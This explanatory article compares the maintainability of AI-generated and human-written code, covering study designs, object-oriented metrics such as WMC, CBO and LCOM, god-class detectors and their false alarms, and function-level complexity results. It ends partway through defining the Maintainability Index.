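# Maintainability of AI-generated code compared with human-written code

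## What is compared when AI-written and human-written code are measured

Maintainability is how easily someone can understand, correct and extend a program without breaking it. Software engineers cared about it long before AI systems wrote any code, because most of a program's cost comes after the first version, from reading, debugging, securing and extending it. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) give this as their reason for examining more than whether generated code works. Language models, which are AI systems trained on very large collections of text and code, now write a growing share of software, so researchers have begun to ask whether their code is harder to maintain than code written by people. Some researchers compare static metrics, which are numbers computed from source code without running it, while others ask someone to change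 the code.

### A small program and its parts

*Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (Zhang, Wen and Tempero, 2026) compares Java versions of the board game Kalah written by students and by AI. The game is small enough to serve as an example here. Each of the two players has six houses and one store, which are all called pits, and every house starts with four seeds. The players take turns sowing seeds around the board, each trying to collect more than the other.

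A Java programmer would normally describe the game as a set of classes. A class is a template for one kind of thing. Its fields hold each thing's data, and its methods operate on that data. When the program runs, it creates objects from the templates: one board, two players, twelve houses and two stores. Three of the classes might look like this.

```java
class Pit {
    int seeds;
    void addSeed() { seeds = seeds + 1; }
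}

class House extends Pit {
    int removeAll() { int n = seeds; seeds = 0; return n; }
}

class Store extends Pit { }
```

Here `seeds` is a field and `addSeed` is a method. The keyword `extends` marks inheritance, so a house and a store each get everything a pit has, and a house can also give up its seeds. A programmer can change how all pits count seeds by editing only `Pit`.

Coupling is the degree to which classes depend on one another. A `Board` class depends on `Pit` because it holds pits, and a `Game` class depends on `Board` and `Player` because it calls their methods. Some coupling is unavoidable because the classes have to work together, but too much means that a change in one class forces changes in several others. Cohesion is the degree to which the methods and fields within a class belong together. `House` is cohesive because everything in it works on the same seeds. A `Board`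 that also read the keyboard and formatted the score would be less cohesive.

The same game could also be written as a single class. It would keep a list of fourteen numbers, with positions 0 to 5 for one player's houses, 6 for that player's store, and 7 to 13 for the other player's houses and store. One long method would read a move, sow the seeds, check for captures and print the board. When Zhang and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for the game without design advice, the median program had one class.

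A code smell is a pattern in working code that suggests to an experienced reader that the code will be hard to change. A very long method is a standard example. A smell in the arrangement of classes, such as one class doing all the work, is called a design smell. Smells are not bugs, and people often disagree about them. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2025), in *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code*, cite research in which human agreement on smells was low, so they count smells relative to human solutions instead of setting an absolute limit.

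Technical debt is the future work that such weaknesses create. The comparison with financial debt is loose, because programmers often take on technical debt without noticing, and nobody has to do the extra work if the program is never changed.

### Why passing the tests is not enough

Zhang and colleagues accepted only programs that passed 19 tests, each of which plays through a complete game. Both the one-class Kalah and the six-class version can pass all of them, because the tests check whether the program behaves correctly, regardless of how its code is arranged.

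Suppose the players then ask for seven houses a side. In the version with classes, a programmer changes the place where `Board` creates its pits, and perhaps the printing. In the one-class version, the numbers 6 and 13 appear in the sowing, the captures, the printing and the check for the end of the game. The programmer has to find every one and work out which sixes refer to the store and which to the number of houses. If the programmer misses one, the game miscounts seeds only on the larger board, which the old tests don't cover.

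*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of cases that test AI systems for "maintainability failures", meaning code that behaves correctly for the task at hand but makes later changes harder to carry out, test or reason about. In the simplest case, an AI system has to extend a function that adds two numbers from one numeric type to four, over three steps. Of the 23 systems tried, 17 wrote a separate copy of the function for each type. Every copy added correctly, but a single generic definition would have done the same work and also covered types that nobody had requested yet.

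Calling code maintainable is partly a prediction about future changes. A generic design, for example, is only better if someone eventually needs to extend it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes every design decision as a compromise with requirements that nobody knows yet. In its example, a code search tool built around text patterns works well until users want to search by the grammatical structure of the code, and then the developer has to rewrite most of it.

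Static metrics are often used to predict maintainability, but how well they do so is open to doubt. Cyclomatic complexity, for instance, is the number of independent paths through a function, which rises with each branch or loop. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of metrics for research software, treats it as an indicator of structural complexity and not as a validated measure of maintainability. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) measures maintainability more directly. It timed people as they modified code, because the international standard ISO 25010 defines maintainability by how effectively and efficiently people can modify a product.

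### Who counts as the author

A useful comparison separates at least two kinds of "AI-written" code: code written by a person with AI help and code written by an AI alone. Ideally, the human-written code used as the baseline comes from people who used no AI.

Borg and colleagues distinguish three generations of AI coding assistant. Code completion tools such as GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, propose the next few lines. Chat assistants, which spread after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, write whole functions on request. Coding agents take a high-level task, read and edit files, run commands, and continue until they report that the task is finished. The label "AI-assisted" covers both a developer who accepts an occasional completion and one who merges an agent's work after a glance, though their code may have little in common.

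Often nobody recorded which programmers used AI. Zhang and colleagues compare student projects from 2021 with projects from 2024 for the same assignment, and label them PreAI and PostAI. The labels refer only to dates, so some of the 2024 students may have used no AI, and how much the others used is unknown. To check whether the 2024 students had handed in a model's work, they ran two models of that period 90 times each on the assignment. Neither model produced a program that passed the tests, which makes it unlikely that students copied whole programs but is little evidence about whether they used AI for parts of the work. In the third group, PureAI, models from 2025 and 2026 wrote the entire program, with up to five attempts at repair.

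### Five ways to make the comparison

The most common design uses short tasks that already have a human answer. Improta and colleagues took functions from more than 34,000 public repositories (a repository is a project's stored code and its history) and had three families of models write each function from its attached description. This produced 787,562 pairs in Python, Java and C. Since both functions in a pair are supposed to do the same job, the choice of task cannot explain a difference between them. The match is imperfect, though, because the human function may have gained checks over years of use that are not in its description, so the model did not have to include them. A lone function also has no classes to arrange, so this design cannot measure inheritance or coupling between classes.

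For those, researchers need whole projects written to the same brief, as with Kalah. Every author gets the same requirements and tests, but decides how many classes there should be and what each one does. This approach limits how much a study can cover. Zhang and colleagues had 150 student submissions and nine sets of up to 90 AI programs, all of them the same small game in the same language. Nobody went on to extend the programs, so we can only infer whether the better-looking designs would have been easier to change.

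Code mined from repositories is more realistic, because people thought it good enough to keep, but its authorship is uncertain. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) describes its own material as "likely AI-generated", and if some human code is mislabelled as AI code, or the reverse, any true difference will look smaller than it is. The tasks may also differ. In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026), AI-generated changes touched more lines and files than human ones and contained a larger share of new code. The AI may write longer code, or developers may give it different tasks, and mined code alone can't show which.

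All three designs measure code at a single point in time. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) identifies this as the main gap in the research, since existing comparisons are mostly static and short-term while technical debt builds up over successive releases. Researchers have followed code over time in two ways. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) tracks open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, against similar projects that did not. The projects are real, but knowing that a project adopted Cursor does not show which lines AI wrote, and teams that adopted it may have been changing in other ways too. Orlanski and colleagues instead have agents extend their own code through a series of three to eight specifications, so the agents must build on their earlier decisions. This makes the AI authorship certain, but no human worked through the same specifications, so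 the agents' code is compared with the histories of unrelated repositories.

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which someone must change the code. Borg and colleagues studied 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some first added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others were then randomly assigned one of the resulting programs and developed it further without AI. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, used an agent to make the later changes. They removed the bodies of certain functions from real projects, had an agent rewrite them, and kept the results that passed the project's existing tests. An agent then did the same follow-on task twice, once starting from the human code and once from the agent code. Because the same agent makes the later change in both conditions, the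 comparison isolates the effect of who wrote the earlier code, to the extent that the tests guarantee that the two versions behave alike.

Neither experiment had a person take over a program that an AI wrote alone. Borg and colleagues had humans change code that humans had written with AI help in 2024, mostly before coding agents. Patel and colleagues had agents change code written by agents, and left out human maintainers because they would have had to recruit a large number of developers. Both experiments also stop after one change, while a program in use may go through hundreds.

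### Which humans

A finding that AI code is "more complex than human code" depends as much on the humans as on the AI, and the humans in these studies were doing very different kinds of work.

Nobody expects to maintain code written for a programming contest. *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms* (2026) examines entries to Google's contests, each written by one person under time pressure and checked with hidden tests. *Removing the Competition from Introductory Competitive Programming* (2026) describes a course that offers bonus credit for tidying such solutions afterwards, because "code that wins a contest" can be opaque to other readers. Paul and colleagues, by contrast, used reference solutions from textbooks and from highly rated answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. These solutions were written to be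 read, and other people had already picked out the good ones.

Automatic checks found duplicated pieces of text in 96% of the student projects studied in *Rookie Mistakes* (2025), and at least one overly complicated method in 71%. A model's code might therefore seem tidy when compared with student work but not when compared with textbook examples.

Established projects vary too widely to provide a neutral standard. *Evaluating Maintainability Prejudices with a Large-Scale Study of Open-Source Projects* (2018) reports the share of code in files longer than 750 lines. The median was about 10% for Java projects and 70% for JavaScript projects. Orlanski and colleagues measured the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions across 473 Python repositories. The average was 0.34, plus or minus 0.22, and the most popular projects did no better than hobby projects. Old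 production code also contains years of fixes and special cases that a newly generated program has not had time to acquire, so comparing the two partly measures age.

Some recent code counted as human-written was written by AI. Any repository active after about 2023 may contain AI-written lines that nobody labelled. Orlanski and colleagues therefore compare each project's history before and after January 2024. This comparison shows whether the human baseline has changed, but it can't identify the lines responsible.

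The published results seem to contradict one another. Improta and colleagues found that AI-written functions had about half the lines and half the branching of their human counterparts, and Zhang and colleagues found that AI projects were smaller overall and mostly had fewer smells for their size. But Paul and colleagues found that code from every model they tried had more smells than the reference solutions, and Orlanski and colleagues found that agent code was roughly twice as repetitive, and twice as concentrated, as the code in human repositories. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of the field, cites a finding that AI code is "shorter yet more complicated" than the reference solutions. The studies used different models, some now several generations old, and different tasks and human programmers, any of which could explain part of the conflict. The choice of metric may explain another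 part. For example, the one-class Kalah has fewer classes than the six-class version and no coupling between them, but all of its complexity is in one place.

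## How class metrics and design smells are computed

A measuring tool can compute metrics for either version of Kalah in seconds. The metrics' definitions are short but leave some decisions to the tool's developer, so two tools can give the same class different scores for the same metric.

### Counting paths through a function

In the 1970s some companies tried to keep programs manageable by limiting the length of each part. IBM's limit was 50 lines. McCabe pointed out in *A Complexity Measure* (1976) that even a 50-line program made of 25 consecutive if-statements can have 33.5 million paths, and nobody will test more than a small fraction of them. A single loop can make the number of paths infinite, so McCabe counted only a basic set of paths, which combine to make all the others. The number of paths in this set is the cyclomatic complexity.

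A function's cyclomatic complexity is *e* − *n* + 2, where *e* is the number of edges in its control-flow graph and *n* is the number of nodes. Each node is a block of statements that always run one after another, and each edge is a possible move from one block to the next.

The sowing step in the one-class Kalah might look like this.

```java
void sow(int house, int opponentStore) {
    int inHand = pits[house];
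    pits[house] = 0;
    int i = house;
    while (inHand > 0) {
        i = (i + 1) % 14;
        if (i != opponentStore) {
            pits[i] = pits[i] + 1;
            inHand = inHand - 1;
        }
    }
}
```

The graph has five nodes: the three setup lines, the `while` test, the move to the next pit with its `if` test, the two lines that drop a seed, and the end. Six edges connect them, so the complexity is 6 − 5 + 2 = 3.

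McCabe's shortcut is to count the conditions and add one. `sow` has one condition in the `while` and one in the `if`, so the result is again 3. Two conditions joined by "and" count as two, because a programmer could write them as nested `if` statements. Lines without conditions add nothing, so a 200-line function with no conditions has a complexity of 1. McCabe advised keeping each function at 10 or below, a limit he called "reasonable, but not magical", but allowed an exception for long lists of separate cases.

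Cyclomatic complexity gives three if-statements in a row the same score as three nested ones, although the nested version is harder to follow. Cognitive complexity, a newer measure from the company SonarSource, adds points for nesting. PMD and SonarQube, two widely used code checkers, both warn when a function scores above about 15 on this measure.

### From functions to classes

Most class metrics come from Chidamber and Kemerer's *A metrics suite for object oriented design* (1992), a working paper that became a journal article in 1994. Each of the suite's six metrics describes a single class.

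Weighted methods per class (WMC) is the sum of the complexities of a class's methods. Chidamber and Kemerer left the choice of complexity measure open. The usual choice is now cyclomatic complexity, according to *Chidamber & Kemerer* in SciTools' manual for Understand, a commercial tool. Zhang and colleagues also use it. But ckjm, a free tool for Java, gives every method a weight of 1, according to its *Metric Descriptions*, so its WMC is the number of methods. If a class has five methods, each with a cyclomatic complexity of 8, its WMC is 40 when methods are weighted by complexity and 5 in ckjm.

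Coupling between object classes (CBO) is the number of other classes a class is connected to. If Kalah's `Board` class holds a list of `Pit` objects and creates `House` and `Store` objects, and `Game` calls `Board`, then `Board` uses three classes and one class uses it. The original definition counts connections in both directions, so `Board` has a CBO of 4. CK, the free Java tool that Zhang and colleagues used, counts only the classes that a class uses, which gives 3, and reports the two-way count separately as "CBO Modified". The choice matters most for a class like `Pit`, which has a one-way CBO of 0 because it uses no other class in the program. `Board`, `House` and `Store` all depend on `Pit`, so a careless change to it could break all three.

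Both CK and ckjm ignore connections to Java's standard library, such as the `String` class. ckjm does so because, according to its *Measurement Details*, those classes are stable compared with the rest of a project.

Depth of inheritance tree (DIT) is the number of levels of parent classes above a class. Every Java class inherits from a built-in class named `Object`, so the lowest possible value is 1. `Pit` has a DIT of 1, and `House` and `Store` have 2. A deeper class inherits more methods, so a reader may have to look through several files to find out what it does. A low value is ambiguous. A program whose maximum DIT is 1 may not have needed inheritance, or its author may have copied the same code into several classes instead of giving them a common parent.

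Response for a class (RFC) is the number of methods that might run when something calls a method of the class. In principle, this requires tracing each call through all the calls that follow from it, which is slow and often inaccurate, so tools approximate it. ckjm counts the class's own methods and the methods they call directly. CK counts only the distinct calls, and Understand counts only the class's methods. For a class with six methods, none inherited, that together call nine methods of other classes, ckjm would report 15, CK 9 and Understand 6.

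The suite also includes the number of immediate subclasses and a measure of cohesion. Nearly every comparison of designs also reports the number of classes in a program, although it is not one of the suite's six metrics. This count, too, depends on the tool. Zhang and colleagues include interfaces in the count, which list methods without supplying the code for them. CK treats a class declared inside another class as a separate class.

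### One class, four cohesion scores

Lack of cohesion in methods (LCOM) varies more between tools than any other metric in the suite. The `Player` class below has two fields and four methods.

```java
class Player {
    String name;
    int seedsWon;
    void win(int n) { seedsWon = seedsWon + n; }
    void reset() { seedsWon = 0; }
    boolean hasMajority() { return seedsWon > 24; }
    String label() { return "Player " + name; }
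}
```

Zhang and colleagues describe LCOM as the proportion of methods that do not use a given field, averaged over all fields. Three of the four methods use `seedsWon`, so its proportion is 0.25. Only `label` uses `name`, so its proportion is 0.75. The average is (0.25 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.5, on a scale from 0, where every method uses every field, to 1.

A slightly different formula is named after Brian Henderson-Sellers, whose 1996 work with Larry Constantine and Ian Graham is the usual reference for LCOM on a 0-to-1 scale. CodeQL's *Member predicate MetricRefType::getLackOfCohesionHS* gives a version that takes the average number of methods that use each field, subtracts the number of methods, then divides the result by one minus the number of methods. `Player` has four methods, and an average of two use each field, so the result is (2 − 4) / (1 − 4), or 0.67.

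Chidamber and Kemerer's own 1994 version of LCOM compares methods in pairs. The score is the number of pairs that share no field minus the number that do, with negative results set to zero. `Player` has four methods, which make six pairs. The three methods that use `seedsWon` form three pairs that share a field, and `label` forms three pairs that share none. The score is 3 − 3 = 0, the best possible. Another version, LCOM4, counts groups of connected methods, and `Player` has two.

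| Version | Calculation | `Player` |
|---|---|---|
| Average over fields | (0.25 + 0.75) / 2 | 0.5 |
| Henderson-Sellers | (2 − 4) / (1 − 4) | 0.67 |
| Pairs of methods (1994) | 3 − 3 | 0 |
| LCOM4 | groups of connected methods | 2 |

All four scores are correct by their own definitions, and few programmers would think this class needed any changes. *A Unified Framework for Cohesion Measurement in Object-Oriented Systems* (Briand, Daly and Wüst, 1998) identifies 15 cohesion measures in the literature, many of them incompletely defined. CK's documentation describes the tool's plain LCOM as unreliable and recommends a normalized version. An LCOM value therefore means little without the formula, and values from two studies are comparable only if both used the same one.

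Averaging over fields can also give a poor design a good score. If a class has a single long method that uses every field, its LCOM is 0 because no method leaves a field unused. The one-class Kalah, with one list of pits and one method, would count as perfectly cohesive. The Henderson-Sellers formula is undefined for a class with only one method because it divides by zero.

### Totals, averages and concentration

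These metrics all describe individual classes, so comparing programs requires values for the whole program. For WMC, CBO and lines of code, Zhang and colleagues use three: the total over all classes, the average per class, and the largest class's percentage of the total, which measures concentration. For LCOM they use the average and the worst class's value, and for DIT only the deepest class's value, because the sum of either metric over a program would be meaningless.

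Here are two invented designs for the same program. The CBO values count only the classes that a class uses.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 2 | 6 |
| WMC of each class | 40, 10 | 20, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 |
| Total WMC | 50 | 60 |
| Average WMC | 25 | 10 |
| Largest share of WMC | 80% | 33% |
| CBO of each class | 1, 0 | 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 |
| Total CBO | 1 | 12 |
| Average CBO | 0.5 | 2 |
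| Largest share of CBO | 100% | 33% |

Design A has a lower total WMC than the other design, but its average WMC per class is two and a half times as high, and 80% of its complexity is in one place. Whether A's code appears simpler in a study therefore depends on whether the study reports totals or averages.

Part of the difference in totals comes from how WMC is calculated. Every method has a complexity of at least 1, so splitting a long method in two adds 1 to the total even if the program makes the same decisions as before. Total WMC is therefore slightly higher when the same work is divided into smaller methods. Total CBO is similarly biased toward programs with few classes, since a single class has no other class to connect to and two classes can have only a few connections between them.

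Concentration is biased in the other direction, against programs with few classes. With two classes, the larger one must hold at least half of the complexity, while with six the minimum is 17%. Design A would score worse than Design B even if its classes had a complexity of 25 each. When AI programs have fewer classes than human ones, part of any difference in concentration therefore comes from the class count alone. The measure can also mean little in a tiny program. Design A's largest CBO share is 100% because the program contains only one connection. The function-level share that Orlanski and colleagues use also works for programs without classes.

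Smell counts also need to be adjusted for size, because a longer program has more places for smells. Smell density, the number of smells per thousand lines, does this, but a single smell can change it a lot in a short program. The median length of the AI models' Kalah programs ranged from 108 to 301 lines, depending on the model and the instructions. One more smell raises the density by about 9 at the shortest of these lengths and by about 3 at the longest.

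### Comparing two groups of programs

A few very large classes can distort an average, so researchers often compare groups with Cliff's delta, which uses only the order of the values. Every program in the first group is paired with every program in the second. Cliff's delta is the proportion of pairs in which the first group's program has the higher value, minus the proportion in which it has the lower value.

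Suppose three AI-generated programs have 45%, 50% and 60% of their complexity in the largest class, and three human-written programs have 30%, 40% and 50%. Pairing each AI-generated program with each human-written one gives nine pairs. The AI-generated program has the higher value in seven pairs and the lower value in one, and the remaining pair is tied. Cliff's delta is therefore (7 − 1) / 9, or 0.67. A delta of 1 would mean that every AI-generated program had a higher value than every human-written program, and −1 would mean the reverse. A delta of 0 would mean that neither group tended to have higher values.

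By convention, the absolute value of delta is negligible below 0.147, small from 0.147, medium from 0.33, and large from 0.474. These labels describe how consistently one group exceeds the other and can mislead about the size of the gap, so a delta is best read alongside the two medians. When Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro specific design advice instead of a broad request for a clear design, the median program grew from 227 lines to 245. The delta was 0.44, which counts as medium, though 18 extra lines would make little difference to a maintainer.

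### How a detector finds a god class

A god class is a class that does too much of a program's work. The best-known rule for finding one comes from Michele Lanza and Radu Marinescu's book *Object-Oriented Metrics in Practice* (2006), and PMD follows it directly. The rule combines three metrics, and PMD flags a class only if it fails on all three.

The detector first reads the source code and lists every class with its methods and fields. It then adds up the cyclomatic complexity of each class's methods and checks whether this total, the WMC, is 47 or more. Next, it measures access to foreign data by counting the fields of other classes that the class uses, either directly or through methods that simply return them. The class fails if the count is above 5. Finally, the detector measures tight class cohesion, which ESSeRE's *Metric definitions* (2019) describes as the proportion of method pairs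 connected by a shared field. The class fails if this is below one third. `Player` has three connected pairs out of six, so its tight class cohesion is 0.5 and it would pass this check.

A larger Kalah program might have a `GameManager` class whose 12 methods have a total complexity of 52. They use eight fields that belong to players, pits and the display. Of the 66 possible pairs of methods, 11 share a field, so the cohesion is 0.17. The class fails all three checks, so the detector reports a god class.

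The rule combines several metrics because a class can be complex for a good reason. A class that calculates the best next move might have a WMC of 80 but work almost entirely on its own data, so the rule would not flag it. A god class is complex, relies on data from other classes, and has largely unrelated methods.

Any fixed threshold produces odd results for classes near it. If a programmer moved one method of complexity 6 out of `GameManager`, its WMC would fall to 46 and the warning would disappear, though the design would barely change. The rule also wouldn't flag either class in Design A, even though one holds 80% of the complexity, because that class's WMC is 40, which is below 47.

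The god-class rule can never flag the one-class Kalah program, however complex it becomes, because there are no other classes whose data it could use. The programs that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote without design advice also had a median total WMC of only 38, below the complexity threshold. A study that counted god classes in one-class programs would find none, and that result might be mistaken for evidence of good design.

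Lanza and Marinescu derived their thresholds from 45 existing systems. Sagenschneider (2026) argues in *Complexity concentration as a god-class and god-method detector* that such thresholds describe the code they came from and must be recalculated if code in general changes. If AI systems tend to distribute complexity differently from people, thresholds fitted to human code could miss problems in AI code or report too many.

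### Style warnings and false alarms

Code checkers report style warnings as well as design smells. Style warnings, such as those for spacing, naming and missing descriptions, concern how pleasant code is to read but have little bearing on how hard it will be to change. Counting both together can hide a serious difference in design. For example, a perfectly formatted program with one enormous class might receive two warnings, while a well-organized program that lacks descriptions might receive forty.

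Earlier research found that AI-written code had fewer SonarQube issues than human code. Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) object in *AI-Generated Smells* that models are good at following formatting rules, so a low total could come mostly from tidy style. They instead distinguish smells inside a function, smells in the relationships between classes, and smells in the dependencies between larger parts of a system. Zhang and colleagues similarly report 11 types of method-level smell separately from 19 types of class-level smell, since one count can rise while the other falls.

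Detectors also raise false alarms. Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby ran PyExamine, a smell detector for Python, on solutions to programming contest problems and checked some of its warnings by hand. One of its rules looks for "shotgun surgery", where a single change forces a programmer to edit many scattered places. PyExamine estimates this risk from how often the code calls the same function, and it flagged `range()`, a built-in function used to repeat something a set number of times. Calling `range()` often does not create this risk, because nobody is going to change it. The tool also mistook ordinary calls to a function's own local objects for excessive reliance on another class. The researchers reported the counts for both rules but left them out of their conclusions. They kept the counts for long methods and long files, which had proved accurate.

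In a larger check, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Functional Correctness*) built ten applications with the AI code editor Cursor and ran SonarQube on them. SonarQube reported 4,805 issues, of which they removed 1,612, about a third, as false positives. The study reports the remaining 3,193 as its result. In one application, a plugin for the website system WordPress, SonarQube flagged the underscores in the class name `Form_Plugin_Admin`, although WordPress's documentation recommends underscores to prevent two plugins from using the same name.

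All 1,612 false positives came from eight recurring patterns. Such errors don't average out in a large sample, because they repeat wherever the same technology appears. If the AI-written programs in a comparison used WordPress more often than the human-written ones, the false positives would make them seem worse. Kashif and colleagues removed an issue only if it clearly contradicted the technology's documentation, so some of the remaining 3,193 issues may not matter to a maintainer either. They didn't check how many real problems SonarQube had missed.

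The results can also depend on the tool. CodeScene, another commercial checker, found 1,305 issues in the same ten applications, and only 133 overlapped with SonarQube's. Most of that difference exists because CodeScene looks for large structures, while SonarQube also looks for many small ones. Still, "number of design issues" has no settled meaning unless a study names the tool.

### Can concentration replace a fixed threshold?

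In October 2026 Sagenschneider tested a god-class detector that adjusts to each codebase. The idea came partly from his earlier study, in which an AI agent given a fixed task produced about the same amount of complexity each time, but the distribution of that complexity varied by factors of three to ten depending on the architecture and instructions. A detector might therefore work better if it looked for classes that stand out from the rest of the codebase rather than classes that exceed a fixed threshold.

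The rule works on each code file separately and takes the cognitive complexity of its most complex function. It then compares this value with the median for the whole repository, using the formula

0.6745 × (value − median) / MAD

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of a file from the median. A result of 3.5 or more counts as an outlier. In a repository with a median of 2 and a MAD of 2, a file whose most complex function scores 13 gets 3.7, so the rule flags it, while a file at 12 gets 3.4 and passes.

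Sagenschneider pre-registered the test, fixing the method and the standard for success before collecting the data. The main sample had 445 repositories in ten languages, but he could test the class-level rule only on the 171 Java repositories, because the god-class definitions exist only for Java. A second sample had 492 Java repositories from MLCQ, a collection of code that professional developers had reviewed for smells. He used half of each sample to choose the complexity measure and to tune a competing detector that uses one fixed cutoff, and the other half for the test. In the main sample, the tuned cutoff was a score of 22.

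The complexity measure was good at identifying the classes that PMD flags as god classes. In a random pair of one god class and one ordinary class from the same repository, the god class has the higher score about 92% of the time in the main sample and 91% in MLCQ. But much of this reflects size. Among files at or above the WMC threshold of 47, the figure dropped to 62%, where 50% would be chance.

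The adjustable rule did not beat the fixed cutoff. These are the results against PMD in the main sample.

| | Adjustable rule | Fixed cutoff of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of PMD's god classes found | 59% | 44% |
| Share of warnings that PMD agreed with | 30% | 44% |
| Share of other classes wrongly flagged | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| Warnings in 21 repositories without a god class | 139 | 19 |

The adjustable rule's overall agreement with PMD was within the margin that Sagenschneider had set in advance, but the result was inconclusive because its additional false alarms were too close to the limit of five percentage points. The result was also inconclusive in MLCQ, where the false alarms were acceptable but the agreement with PMD may have fallen short by more than the margin. The comparison favoured the fixed cutoff because PMD's own definition consists of fixed thresholds. A cutoff tuned on one sample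 worked almost as well on the other, which suggests that one scale is good enough for human-written code.

The human labels are a harder test for every detector, including PMD. MLCQ's reviewers labeled 204 of 1,827 classes as "blobs", another name for god classes. PMD flagged 236 classes, but the reviewers agreed on only 31% of them. PMD also missed nearly two thirds of the classes the reviewers labeled as blobs. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, PMD scored 0.24, the adjustable rule scored 0.20, and checking only whether WMC was at least 47 scored 0.23. The checks on foreign data and cohesion therefore added little, at least for predicting these reviewers' labels.

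Some of the disagreement probably comes from the reviewers. They received no definition of the smell and saw each class without the rest of its repository, and earlier research had found that developers agree only moderately about god classes. Tools and reviewers agreed much better about long methods, where simply flagging functions with a cognitive complexity of 15 or more scored 0.57. A study's count of long or complicated methods is therefore easier to trust than its count of god classes.

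The classes that the adjustable rule wrongly flagged were mostly small, with a median of 113 lines, and just over half of them contained one very complex function. The god classes it missed were large, with a median of 32 methods, and their complexity was spread over many moderately complex functions. Looking for a very complex function is therefore a poor substitute for measuring a class's share of the whole program.

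Sagenschneider then read a sample of the flagged classes without seeing PMD's results and had Claude Fable 5.1, an AI model from Anthropic, do the same. They put only 21 of 40 classes in the same category. Sagenschneider thought that most of the extra warnings were for classes with too many responsibilities, while the model thought that most of those classes had a single job. They largely agreed only on whether a class worked mainly on other objects' data, a question of coupling. A program that reads a complicated file format may need one very complex class, and complexity alone can't distinguish that class from one that does work belonging in other classes.

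Sagenschneider concludes that detectors need a better measure of coupling. He acknowledges that this conclusion suits his interests, because he maintains a software framework designed around the same idea. The repositories in both samples contained code written largely by people, so the test could not show whether thresholds fitted to human code are inaccurate for AI-written code.

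## Short programs: complexity, repetition and smells in single functions and files

Most comparisons of AI-written and human-written code look at single functions or files. The largest is the September 2026 benchmark by Improta and colleagues. They gave each model a function's description, name and parameters, and the model wrote the rest. They tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, in Python, Java and C. They also tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 in Python and Java and gpt-oss-20B in C. All four models were old or small by the time the study appeared.

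### Half the length and fewer branches

These are the averages per function, with the three models for each language combined.

| | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, human | 12.8 | 14.1 | 26.4 |
| Lines, AI | 6.6 | 7.8 | 11.4 |
| Cyclomatic complexity, human | 4.0 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| Cyclomatic complexity, AI | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Maintainability Index, human | 60.6 | 59.8 | 52.1 |
| Maintainability Index, AI | 68.5 | 66.7 | 62.2 |

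On average, the AI functions were about half as long as the human ones and 55% to 61% as complex, but the models differed widely. In C, gpt-oss-20B's functions had an average complexity of 4.7, not far below the human 6.0, while DeepSeek-Coder's averaged 2.0.

Shorter functions have less room for branches, so total complexity doesn't show whether AI code is simpler line for line. Dividing average complexity by average length suggests that AI code is more complex per line. In Python, AI functions had 3.8 points of complexity per ten lines and human functions had 3.2, and AI functions also scored higher in Java and C. *Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful* (2024) similarly reports that code from OpenAI's GPT-4o was less complex than human code in total but more complex after adjusting for size. A result like this may explain the phrase "shorter yet more complicated", which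 *Beyond Passing Tests* cites.

But part of the reversal arises because every function has a minimum complexity of 1, which adds more per line in a short function. Without that 1, human functions had 2.4 branches per ten lines in Python and AI functions had 2.2. The figures were 1.9 and 1.6 in Java, and 1.9 and 2.0 in C. So there is little difference per line, and the AI functions have fewer branches mainly because they are shorter.

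Improta and colleagues think the AI-generated functions are shorter because the models left out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. They could not confirm this by running the code, because they had no tests for the almost 800,000 functions, but their warning counts are consistent with this explanation. The models had to keep the human function's parameters but often did not use them. Pylint, a code checker for Python, found about 27,000 unused parameters in the human functions, 33,000 in GPT-3.5's, 112,000 in DeepSeek-Coder's and 213,000 in Qwen's. An unused parameter suggests that some of the intended work is missing, and it can mislead the next programmer into thinking that it matters.

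*Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful* gives the example of a hash map written by GPT-4o. A hash map stores each value in a slot calculated from its key, and two keys can end up with the same slot. The human version checked for this, but GPT-4o's did not. The check raised the human version's cyclomatic complexity, so GPT-4o's code looked simpler without it.

Newer models may not write such short functions. Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, on 600 of the tasks. Its functions were 99% as long as the human ones in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C. The code checkers found 933 problems in its code and 947 in the human code. However, the 600 tasks were not typical, because Improta and colleagues had selected those on which at least two of the older models had each produced three or more warnings. Longer code tends to produce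 more warnings, so the selection favoured tasks on which models write a lot, and the older models' functions may also have been closer to human length on these tasks. Still, the claim that AI functions are half the size of human ones is based on models that few programmers would choose today.

### Why short code gets a high Maintainability Index

The Maintainability Index combines several metrics into one score, on which higher is supposed to mean easier to maintain. Improta and colleagues use Microsoft's version of a formula by Oman and Hagemeister, which runs from 0 to 100:

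(171 − 5.2 ln *V* − 0.23 *C* − 16.2 ln *L*) × 100 / 171

*L* is the number of lines, *C* is the cyclomatic complexity and ln is the natural logarithm. *V* is the Halstead volume, another measure of code size. It is the number of tokens (names, numbers, keywords and symbols) multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct tokens.

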